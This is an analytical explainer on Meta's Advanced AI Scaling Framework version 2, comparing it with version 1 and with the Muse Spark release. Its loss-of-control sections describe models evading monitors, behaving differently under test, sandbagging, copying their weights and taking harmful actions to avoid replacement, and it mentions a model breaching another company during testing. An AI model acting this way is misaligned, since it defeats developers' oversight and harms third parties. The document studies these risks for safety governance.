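# Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Version 2 (April 2026)

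## What the framework is and what changed from version 1

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains the company's rules for its most capable AI models. It covers catastrophic risk in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta rates each model at one of three risk levels, and the rating determines which safeguards the model needs before Meta may develop it further or release it. Meta dated the text 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day with a new model, Muse Spark. Version 2 replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, here called version 1. By October 2026 Meta was citing a framework under another name, so version 2 may no longer be in force.

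Documents of this kind, usually called frontier safety policies or frameworks, set out in advance which capabilities would worry a company, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025 twelve developers had published one. METR counted eight of them, including Meta, as having conditions under which they would halt development. The commitments were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, so the exact wording matters more than it would in an ordinary corporate statement.

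Meta wrote its first framework to keep a promise it made in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and the company would continue with a model only if the residual risk (what remains once safeguards are in place) stayed below them. "In the extreme", the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Turing Prize-winning researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until the companies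 can make them safe. Signatories could change their approach if they published the changes and their reasons.

Meta released version 1 on 3 February 2025, and in its newsroom Meta (2025) linked it to the Seoul pledge. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, holds a text with the same date labelled version 1.1, which Meta (2025) calls the "first iteration" of the framework. The change log at the back of version 2 lists only an initial version and version 2.0. It is unclear whether version 1.1 changed the text first published, but the passages METR quotes from Meta's framework on thresholds and on chemical and biological weapons agree with version 1.1.

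### From outcomes to risk levels

Both versions use the same method. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes huge financial losses. It then describes threat scenarios, which are courses of events that could be enough to cause that outcome, and identifies the capabilities a model would need to contribute to them. Tests for those capabilities help determine the rating.

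The framework covers an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to simulate a causal path to the outcome, and the harm must be catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses its other safety processes for harms that build up slowly or that people can partly repair.

Meta reworded the "net new" criterion without recording this in the change log. In version 1, Meta asked whether anyone could already bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources. In version 2, Meta asks whether anyone could do so with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Rival models are existing tools, so under the old wording a dangerous ability arguably stopped counting as new once one company had released a model with it. The new wording prevents this when Meta selects outcomes. The same problem remains in Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment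 that measures how much a model helps people with a task, because the control group still has access to existing AI models.

The ratings depend mostly on two phrases. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is the essential controlling factor. In version 1, Meta explained the stricter phrase as meaning that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". For example, if a group could have carried out an attack slowly with textbooks and search engines, a model that lets it finish in a fraction of the time substantially contributes to the attack but does not uniquely enable it.

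The table compares the levels, which Meta calls "risk thresholds." Meta calls safeguards "mitigations." A model's weights are the learned parameters that make it up, so anyone who steals them has the model.

| | Version 1 (text labelled 1.1) | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical:** meaning | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to any threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment |
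| **Critical:** action | "Stop development": pause, try safeguards, look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe; no further development until Meta has found such barriers or identified adequate safeguards | "Develop with Mitigations": develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only if validated safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| **Critical:** security | Access for a small number of experts; protection against hacking and theft as far as feasible and "commercially practicable" | Heightened access controls on the weights, with the same qualification |
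| **High:** meaning | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any | Deployment could substantially contribute to any threat scenario |
| **High:** action | "Do not release": add safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations": deploy only if validated safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| **High:** security | Access for a core research team; protection against hacking and theft | Heightened access controls on the weights; protection against tampering and theft |
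| **Moderate** ("moderate or lower" in version 2): meaning | No significant uplift | Relevant capabilities, but no substantial contribution in any plausible development or deployment |
| **Moderate:** action | "Release" | "Deploy" |

### The change log against the old text

According to the change log, "substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main test for both the high and the critical level. That is right about the critical level and misleading about the high one. In version 1 a model was already high-risk if it gave significant uplift, which Meta explained as significantly better performance on key tasks needed to produce a catastrophic outcome. It is hard to think of a model that does this without being a material factor. "Material" may be a slightly lower bar than "significant", and version 2 has "could" where version 1 has "provides", but neither phrase comes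 with a number. (Version 2 does add example scores for particular tests.)

Version 2 closes a gap between version 1's high and critical risk levels. In version 1, the high level excluded any model that enabled a threat scenario, while the critical level included only models that uniquely enabled one. A model that enabled an attack that was also possible by other means therefore fit neither level. Version 2 classifies such a model as at least high-risk.

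The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is mostly a new label, though it looks like a retreat. Version 1 already called for reducing a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and Meta could release moderate-risk models. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* also interprets version 1 as holding such a model back until safeguards had reduced the risk. However, in version 1's chapter on implementation, Meta wrote of a model rated high that "we will not release the frontier AI externally", and then immediately discussed testing safeguards in models not meant for external release. This could mean that the safeguards were for internal use only and the ban was permanent. The more natural reading is that the ban lasted as long as the rating, but the text is ambiguous.

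Version 2 is at least clearer about what the ban covers. Version 1 classed a model running in Meta's own products as a "closed deployment" and reserved the word "externally" for wider kinds of release, so it was unclear whether the ban applied to a chatbot inside WhatsApp. Meta now uses "deployment" for everything from use by its own staff to publishing weights, though it says some requirements apply only to some kinds of deployment. Version 2 also requires that the safeguards be validated, whereas version 1 required only that Meta implement them.

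Version 2 makes two substantive changes to the critical level. Under version 1, a model had to be the indispensable cause of a threat scenario, and even then Meta would check whether other barriers still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could lower the rating to high. Version 2 drops this step. It also adds a second criterion, under which a model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta's examples of how this could happen for chemical and biological risks are theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own autonomous action, so a model can reach the critical level before anyone outside the company has used it.

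The consequences of a rating are less strict than in version 1, though the difference is smaller than the labels suggest. Version 1's "stop development" was closer to a pause, since work could resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards. Version 2's table permits development if risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define. The text below the table is stricter, allowing Meta to continue only if its risk assessments are complete and it has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. That requires more than version 1 did, because showing that a safeguard works is harder than identifying one. But version 2 drops the explicit order to stop. Under version 1, a model that merely appeared to uniquely enable a scenario triggered a pause while Meta investigated. In version 2, readers have to infer the pause from the words "only continue".

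The Seoul pledge also has to be inferred from version 2. If nothing brings the risk down, Meta's conditions for development and deployment both fail, so it may not develop or deploy the model. Version 1 opened with a reference to the Seoul commitments, but the corresponding passage in version 2 does not mention them. Meta has not given reasons for the change. Under the commitments, as announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies are expected to give reasons when they revise their approach. Meta also promises in version 2 to record a justification in the change log, but the April 2026 entry only describes what changed. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "more rigorous" and does not mention the removal of "Stop".

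### Why a stricter trigger came with a softer consequence

A plausible explanation is that the two changes depended on each other. A company can attach "stop" to a condition it hardly ever expects to meet, such as "uniquely enable", since almost any attack has more than one possible source of help. But a developer whose models keep improving should expect to reach "material factor", perhaps with every new generation, and an automatic stop would then shut down ordinary product work. So the lower trigger more or less required a consequence that Meta could satisfy with safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, describes setting thresholds as challenging because the understanding of AI risk is still nascent, which is also a reason to be wary of tying drastic steps to a single threshold.

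Meta's plans for releasing its models may also have influenced the change. In version 1, Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly, while in version 2 it writes more loosely of sharing weights where that is consistent with the framework. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals out of a model, and Meta can no longer filter or monitor how people use it. A rule of deploying with safeguards therefore suits a company much better if it keeps its strongest models on its own servers than if it releases their weights.

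Version 2 drops version 1's explicit stop but is better suited to catching a model that becomes dangerous inside the company, a risk version 1 addressed mainly by limiting access. Whether this trade makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what one expects to go wrong. If the worry is that safeguards will fail and that a company under commercial pressure will persuade itself that they work, the explicit stop had some value because employees and regulators could point to it. Under version 2 they would have to argue about whether the safeguards were sufficient, and Meta makes that judgement itself.

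### A wider scope

Loss of control is a new risk area. In version 1, Meta mentioned automated AI research only as something that might enhance a model's other capabilities, and deception only as something that might make tests unreliable. In version 2, Meta names two failures that would have to come before many of the disasters an uncontrolled system might cause, rather than listing the disasters themselves. One is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, for instance because new capabilities emerge faster than the company can test for them. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, because it disables its monitors or learns to behave acceptably when monitored. The change log also mentions nuclear and radiological risks and "physical autonomy", meaning AI that operates drones, robots or infrastructure. Meta treats these as research topics and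 leaves them out of the ratings because it considers the methods for evaluating them too immature.

Version 2 changes the definition of Frontier AI, which determines which models the framework covers. According to the change log, version 1 covered models that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Version 1's glossary does use that word, but its opening section says "match or exceed", the wording from the AI Seoul Summit. Under the narrower definition, a company catching up with its rivals could have released all its models without applying its own framework.

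In version 2 a new or substantially modified general-purpose model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable in a covered risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training.

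The comparison with Meta's own earlier models probably matters most, because a model no longer has to be the world's most capable to be covered. Surpassing its predecessor in one risk area may be enough. The compute criterion serves as a backstop, since Meta can count operations without predicting what a model will be able to do. However, Meta may change the compute threshold as standards or industry practice evolve.

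The change log does not mention the outcomes, but Meta rewrote several of them. In cybersecurity, version 1 required the model to automate a complete attack on a corporate network with best-practice defences. Under version 2, a substantial contribution is enough and the defences need only be typical for the kind of target, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The same harm condition now applies to the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws, where Meta kept its standard of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. For fraud, Meta now counts the automation of some stages of a scam, where version 1 required the entire chain. It also now compares costs with what is feasible without frontier AI instead of with black-market prices.

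The chemical and biological outcomes changed less. The entry on novel biological weapons is the same in both versions. Meta extended the entry on skilled actors and high-impact weapons to cover chemical weapons. For less skilled groups, it dropped a scenario about carrying out laboratory procedures consistently and added one about making an otherwise low-impact attack worse. On balance, these changes widen the scope, but the dropped laboratory scenario was one of the more concrete things to test.

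### The critical level's internal tension

The definition of the critical level is partly inconsistent with the action prescribed for it. By one of the two routes, a model is critical only if the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context", yet the prescribed action is to deploy the model once safeguards have mitigated that risk. If the risk cannot be mitigated, Meta can never meet this condition, so the rule amounts to a ban, although it is worded as permission. If Meta does meet the condition, the model should not have been rated critical by that route. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that ratings describe a model before safeguards, because judging whether a risk can be mitigated requires considering safeguards. Version 1 had much the same definition, but the prescribed action was "Stop", which followed from it.

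The words "proposed deployment context" may explain this. A risk that Meta cannot mitigate in a model with public weights may be manageable in a hosted service with filters and vetted users, so Meta could change its deployment plan and rate the model again. Safeguards may also improve with time. Either reading leaves Meta considerable discretion, because it chooses the context it proposes.

Security for the weights raises a similar difficulty. Meta concedes that the access restrictions a critical model requires are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development needs more people to work with the model. Yet Version 2 labels that level "Develop with Mitigations" and replaces the old limit to a small number of experts with unspecified "heightened access controls". Meta promises those controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable",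 and the glossary does not define "commercially practicable". In both versions, this qualification applies to critical models but not to high-risk ones, so Meta's written promise to protect the weights is firmer for the less dangerous model.

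## How a model is tested and given a risk level

In cybersecurity, for example, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, which is a devastating cyberattack that AI has made substantially easier or cheaper. In the matching threat scenario, attackers break into an organisation with ordinary defences, spending much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. A model could help them if it had certain "enabling capabilities", such as planning and carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. Hacking exercises measure those capabilities, and Meta uses the results to choose the risk level.

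Meta publishes the outcomes, the scenarios and some example capabilities. It withholds the detailed steps within each scenario while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Without those steps, outsiders can't check whether the tests cover every step that matters.

Meta describes the risk level as an "aggregation" of many assessments, but one scenario is enough for a high rating, so low risk in one area does not offset high risk in another.

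### Which outcomes count

An outcome must meet four criteria. "Plausible" is the most misleadingly named, because it depends on whether Meta can simulate a path to the outcome. The framework therefore excludes a harm that experts consider likely if nobody knows how to simulate it. The "catastrophic" criterion is more straightforward and excludes serious harm that is limited in scale, such as a single successful fraud.

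Meta applies the "net new" criterion to an outcome "as described", and the description can include the scale, the attacker and the cost. Criminals have run long romance and investment scams for years, but a scam operation that reaches far more victims for much less money can still count as new. The criterion excludes harm that the same people could already cause at the same scale and cost.

The last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", excludes slow harms that people can correct as they develop. Loss of control fits this criterion awkwardly, because a company that can no longer evaluate its models has not yet suffered a catastrophe. Meta addresses this in a footnote by assuming that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped performing as intended.

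### Testing without safeguards

Meta typically tests a version of the model that has no safeguards yet, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. Someone who gets around the refusal or steals the weights may still get the dangerous help. Meta can call a model "high risk" and still release it because the label describes the model before safeguards, as in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

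The initial tests are meant to rule out risk quickly. If a model does badly on them, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower and can stop testing. If it does well, Meta moves on to slower and more realistic assessments, such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results from the model.

The tests are only useful if a low score reflects low ability, so they depend heavily on elicitation, Meta's effort to draw out the most a model can do. Meta keeps some tests away from the teams that train its models, to reduce the risk that a model becomes good at a test without its score reflecting its ability. When a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, Meta gives it suitable software and a high limit on how much text it can process. Staff then review the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix.

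How thoroughly Meta tests a model depends on who will have access to it. For cybersecurity, Meta tests only the base model if the model is for internal use. If it plans to offer the model in its own products or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), it adds tools and scaffolding, the supporting software that helps a model act as an agent. If it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, Meta also fine-tunes the model to see how much more capable it becomes. Outside cybersecurity, Meta likewise commits to training the model in the relevant dangerous domain before it releases weights or offers fine-tuning, to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. This training is optional for other releases.

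Because of this stronger testing, the same model could be rated moderate risk if offered as a chatbot and high risk if released for download. The framework is weakest on internal use, because its cybersecurity test for internal models does not measure what a model could do after a thief fine-tuned the stolen weights and added tools to them.

### Cybersecurity

Meta's most precise rule concerns simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. A simple challenge has one target and minimal defences, and takes a few steps to solve. The model works "unguided", which means it isn't given the intermediate steps, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

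The score is pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If a model scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high for the planned deployment and holds that deployment back until harder tests are complete.

One sentence in Meta's list of rules reverses this. Read literally, it means that a model would take the harder tests if it scored *below* the threshold. This is almost certainly a drafting error, judging by the explanation before the list and the two rules after that sentence.

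A pass@10 of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 13% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.87^10, or about 25%, so its pass@10 is

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75.

A model that fails seven times out of eight can therefore reach the threshold. Counting the best of ten attempts is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually try again and needs to succeed only once.

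But a real model doesn't have the same chance of success on every challenge. On Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges, Meta found that Muse Spark succeeded on 65.4% of single attempts and had a pass@10 of 79.0%. If its chance had been 65.4% on every challenge, its pass@10 would have been above 99.9%. The gap suggests that the model solves some challenges fairly reliably and others almost never. A model that always solves three quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest also has a pass@10 of 75%, so models that just reach the threshold can have single-attempt success rates anywhere from 13% to 75%. Results by category can also be rough, since Cybench's smallest category has only two challenges and a single one can decide whether a model reaches the threshold there.

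The harder tests are closer to real attacks. For attacks on networks, Meta uses simulated corporate systems with several machines and standard defences. It rates a model high if, for example, the model completes at least one such challenge from start to finish within ten attempts without setting off an alert. For the discovery of unknown software flaws, a model would be rated high if, for example, it wrote working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software, where an attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Meta presents these as examples of "reliable and consistent success", but one success in ten attempts is hardly consistent, so a model would be rated high sooner under the examples than under the principle they illustrate.

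For fraud, Meta and outside experts study how scams work, look for the biggest bottlenecks that AI could remove, and set a test and a threshold for each bottleneck instead of using a general score. This lets Meta adapt as scams change, but readers can't tell from the framework alone what result would make a model high-risk.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta distinguishes three outcomes by the skill of the people involved and the novelty of the weapon:

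- People with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons with a medium impact.
- Highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta doesn't list the case of unskilled people obtaining high-impact weapons. A model that made this possible would presumably have met one of the other descriptions first.

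The relevant capabilities range from graduate-level scientific knowledge, explained in a way a non-expert can follow, to the use of specialised biological design software. Meta tests them with automated questions, red-teaming and studies with human participants. It compares the results with expert performance where it can. But it gives no score at which a model becomes high-risk, so this rating depends more on judgement than the cybersecurity rating does. For Muse Spark, Meta also used tasks based on obstacles that would otherwise stop or deter attackers, and graded whether the model's answers were likely or only possible ways past them.

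The published figures apply to the safeguards. Meta uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, as an example of what it would accept before external deployment. A model above the moderate level should refuse, or otherwise respond safely, at least 80% of the time. The minimum is 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks, which word or disguise requests to get past refusals. Meta may require more from a more dangerous model or in a riskier deployment.

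The 80% figure is fairly demanding by current standards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public, and only nine models refused at least 80% of them. The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. If Meta applied the illustrative criterion to open releases, its model would have to refuse much more reliably than any open-weight model in the study, and Meta would also have to show that the refusals survive further training by outsiders.

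But a model can pass while answering many dangerous questions. Meta used an earlier version of BioTIER with 501 prompts, all in harmful categories. A model that scores 80% could give unsafe responses to 100 of them, and one that scores 40% could do so for about 300. Those failures may also be concentrated in one topic, which an average score can hide. Marshall and colleagues found that a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the questions that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and that most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

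The score is also a poor measure of how much harm an answer could do. The researchers recorded only whether a model provided the substance of what the user asked for. They didn't assess whether the answer was accurate, complete or usable, so a wrong answer counts the same as an excellent one. They asked each question directly in a single message, whereas a determined user can split a request into parts or keep rephrasing it.

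Persistence matters because a refusal rate is an average over attempts, while pass@10 counts the best of ten. If a model refused a request 80% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. This figure is only an illustration, because in practice a model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time. Meta assumes a persistent attacker when it measures hacking ability but does not clearly do so in its refusal criterion.

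The attacks behind the 40% figure are limited too. In the Muse Spark tests, Meta applied five fixed templates in the same way to every prompt. Attackers who adapt to the model's replies are harder to stop, and Meta says it plans to investigate such attacks. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta promises to consider adversaries with "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques", which is a higher standard than testing with five templates.

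Refusal rates also change after release. Marshall and colleagues retested four hosted models within weeks and found that the rates for three had shifted by 12 to 28 percentage points. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, so it would have met Meta's figure in May and missed it in July. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 28 points over a similar period. A test at launch can't establish that a hosted model will stay safe, so Meta says it will keep monitoring its safeguards after deployment.

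BioTIER covers only biology. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists chemical topics and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) as future work. Meta has added its own attacks and built a separate chemistry test, but the framework contains no equivalent figure for chemical weapons.

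### Loss of control

Meta tests in two stages for the two loss-of-control outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Evaluation could fail because AI development outpaces testing or because a model behaves differently in tests than in use.

The first stage, the capability checkpoint, uses relatively simple tasks to test whether the model can do substantial software work on its own, deliberately perform differently on selected tests when prompted to, and pursue a side task that conflicts with its main one without doing much worse at the main one. If a model meets none of the checkpoints, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it meets at least one, it goes on to harder tests.

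In the second stage, Meta checks whether the model can do research representative of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta, and whether it can recognise tests or monitoring and get around them undetected. The ability to hide behaviour counts if Meta "cannot rule out" it with reasonable confidence. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that is good at hiding an ability would leave little evidence of it. If the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta uses more threat modelling and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) to decide whether the risk is high or critical. No test score separates high from critical in any of the three areas.

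### The two-hour checkpoint

The software checkpoint is the easiest to compare with outside measurements. A model meets it if it can "autonomously and consistently" complete software engineering tasks that take a human professional two hours or more. Later in the framework, Meta describes the checkpoint as success "in most cases", which is a weaker requirement.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 cut METR's recent estimates by up to 20%, which would still leave GPT-5 well above two hours. If "in most cases" means more than half, the best models had probably passed this checkpoint months before Meta published version 2.

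"Consistently" is harder to satisfy, because a model with a time horizon of exactly two hours fails half of its two-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter and closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. But by May 2026 METR had put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks very likely completes most two-hour ones, so the strongest models probably meet the stricter wording too. For these models, the checkpoint no longer rules much out, and the rating depends on the second stage.

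Meta seems to interpret "consistently" fairly loosely in its tests of Muse Spark. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and selected those that would take a person more than an hour. It treated a score of about 50% as a sign of the necessary engineering ability. For machine-learning work, it looked for a medal-level result in 60% of a set of past competitions. Meta calls these figures reference points that "do not automatically determine risk classifications", so it uses a broader judgement to rate even a model that exceeds them.

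Progress in AI as a whole can also count as evidence in the second stage. In a footnote, Meta says progress is "substantially accelerating" if, in several major areas such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, a model saturates benchmarks within six months of their release. Saturating a benchmark means scoring so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models. This must happen for at least two of the latest benchmarks released in each area within an 18-month period.

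This gives Meta something it can count, but the measure depends on how hard researchers make their benchmarks. A run of easy benchmarks would look like acceleration, and real acceleration could go unnoticed if the benchmarks were very hard. The measure also lags, because the definition applies only after researchers have released at least two benchmarks in each area and models have mastered them.

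### What a model tends to do

A model that can evade oversight may not be inclined to, so Meta also tests its tendencies. For models that reach checkpoint capabilities, the framework gives illustrative limits of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment. Meta explains that MASK measures how well a model sticks to what it believes under pressure to say otherwise, so a higher score is better. Agent Misalignment, which Meta's Muse Spark report calls Agentic Misalignment, measures how often a model acting as an agent takes harmful actions to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced, so a lower score is better.

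These limits are loose, since a model could take harmful actions in half of the test scenarios and still be acceptable. Two of the three rival models in Meta's comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0% on Agentic Misalignment and above 80% on MASK. Gemini 3.1 Pro just missed the Agentic Misalignment limit with 51.4% and just met the MASK limit with 44.1%. The limits would catch a model with unusually bad tendencies but would not require models to behave as well as the better ones already do.

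Neither score is fully reliable. The scenarios put models under artificial pressure, so they may exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta treats the results as one input to a wider assessment and may revise the limits as its methods improve.

### Risks left out of the ratings

Meta leaves areas it calls "emerging" out of the ratings, including nuclear and radiological risks and physical autonomy. It argues that access to materials limits nuclear risk much more than access to expert information does. For physical autonomy, Meta may in future test models in a simulated environment. If a model can't accomplish simple or moderately complex goals there, Meta may conclude that it can't do so in the real world either.

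The other two emerging areas concern loss of control. One is the gradual loss of people's capacity to oversee AI, for instance because their skills decline after long reliance on it. The other is loss of containment, in which a system copies its weights elsewhere or acquires money or computing power on its own. Leaving out loss of containment is odd because Meta's definition of loss of control includes being unable to contain a system. Meta published tests of whether Muse Spark would copy itself to another server, but considered the methods too weak to inform the risk assessment directly. A worrying result in such a test can therefore appear in Meta's reports without changing the model's rating.

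## Who decides, and how the rules were applied to Muse Spark and later models

Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk use test results to rate a model and decide on its release. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* names Alexandr Wang as the Chief AI Officer. The director works under the Chief AI Officer and is responsible for risk assessments, safeguards, published reports and updates to the framework.

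Meta divides the process into three stages. In the first, "anticipate", staff write down what they expect of a planned model, including its abilities, computing needs and how Meta will release it. They also choose and test a "reference class" of comparable models to compare the new model with as it develops. Meta holds periodic workshops with experts to look for threat scenarios it has missed. In the second stage, "evaluate and mitigate", staff test the model, the two officials assign a risk level, and staff add safeguards. In the third, "decide", Meta estimates the residual risk and several teams review the estimate. Meta then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

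Version 2 is inconsistent about who approves a deployment. Under the passage on the third stage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director decides. Under the passage on accountability, the Director handles deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Perhaps Meta means that the Director settles routine cases and the Chief AI Officer makes the final decision, but under the first passage the Director alone could approve a high-risk model. Oddly, assigning a rating requires both of them. In its account of the Muse Spark release, Meta names both as key decision-makers on the ratings but doesn't say which of them approved the launch.

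The ambiguity probably matters less than the fact that both officials belong to the organisation that builds the models. Meta has other checks. An internal governance team periodically reviews risk management, and the board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance". Version 2 gives neither an explicit veto over a frontier model. However, Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch, and that review could in practice stop a launch.

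### What Meta promised to disclose

Meta's main promise is to publish a preparedness report for each Frontier AI release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Meta may redact trade secrets but must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. It must produce a new report for a model trained from scratch, for a significant update that uses substantially more computing power or crosses a risk threshold, and for an existing model whose new tools make it materially more capable in a risk area. A model keeps its old rating after smaller changes.

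Meta published a report for Muse Spark dated 28 April 2026, twenty days after Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the model. Version 2 sets no deadline, so Meta can call that timely. An earlier edition may have appeared closer to the launch; if not, people used the model for almost three weeks before they could read why Meta considered it safe. At launch, Meta described Muse Spark as within safe margins in every risk category it had evaluated, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026). That matches the report's rating with safeguards, but the report also rated the model high-risk in one area without them.

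Version 2 calls for Meta to publish a model spec, a description of how it intends each model to behave, then test how well models follow it and report the results. Meta had not yet published the promised spec when it finished the Muse Spark report, and instead tested the model against "an internal behavior specification". Readers could see the scores for honesty and deference to instructions, but not the specification used to produce them.

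Meta says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from models its own staff use and give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate". It does not promise to publish these summaries, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps this commitment.

In April, Meta had a general complaints policy but was still developing a whistleblower protocol for breaches of the framework. Under the protocol, employees will be able to report anonymously, receive updates and have explicit protection from retaliation. But every report will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director, as well as the internal governance team. An employee who believes that one of those two wrongly approved a model would be reporting the decision partly to the person who made it.

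Meta also promises to update a model's preparedness report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident. This could apply to the incident Meta disclosed in August 2026, in which a model breached another company during testing. But if that model was still unreleased, there may have been no report to update.

### The Muse Spark decision

Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. It rated the residual risk with safeguards as moderate or lower and released the model in its assistant, Meta AI. The table compares some of the results with the figures Meta gives in version 2 or, for MLE-bench, in the Muse Spark report.

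| Test | Muse Spark | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (refusing dangerous biology questions) | 98.0% | At least 80% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges, best of ten attempts) | 79.0% | 75% in any category of simple challenge leads to harder tests |
| MLE-bench (past machine-learning competitions) | 15.8 | Medal-level result in 60% of competitions |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 89.1% | At least 40% |
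| Agentic Misalignment (harmful actions as an agent) | 47.7% | At most 50% |

Meta rated Muse Spark high as a precaution, because the model did well enough that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to one of the framework's chemical or biological threat scenarios. The model scored substantially above human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On tasks based on the obstacles an attacker would face, it scored 66.7 for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for carrying out an operation. An unnamed open-weight model scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0 on the same tasks. Much of the dangerous help was therefore already available for download, and Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little. It still rated the model high, as the reworded "net new" criterion in version 2 would suggest.

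Meta then added three kinds of safeguard, which refuse dangerous questions, detect and deter people who keep trying, and look for worrying patterns in users' activity over time. Meta gives few details of the last two because disclosure could weaken them, so the public evidence is mostly about refusals.

That evidence is good, since a 98% refusal rate on the 501 questions Meta used leaves about ten unsafe answers. The comparison with rivals is less informative than it looks, because Meta tested its own complete product but tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through APIs, without any extra protections their makers add to their own apps. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% of the questions even under those conditions.

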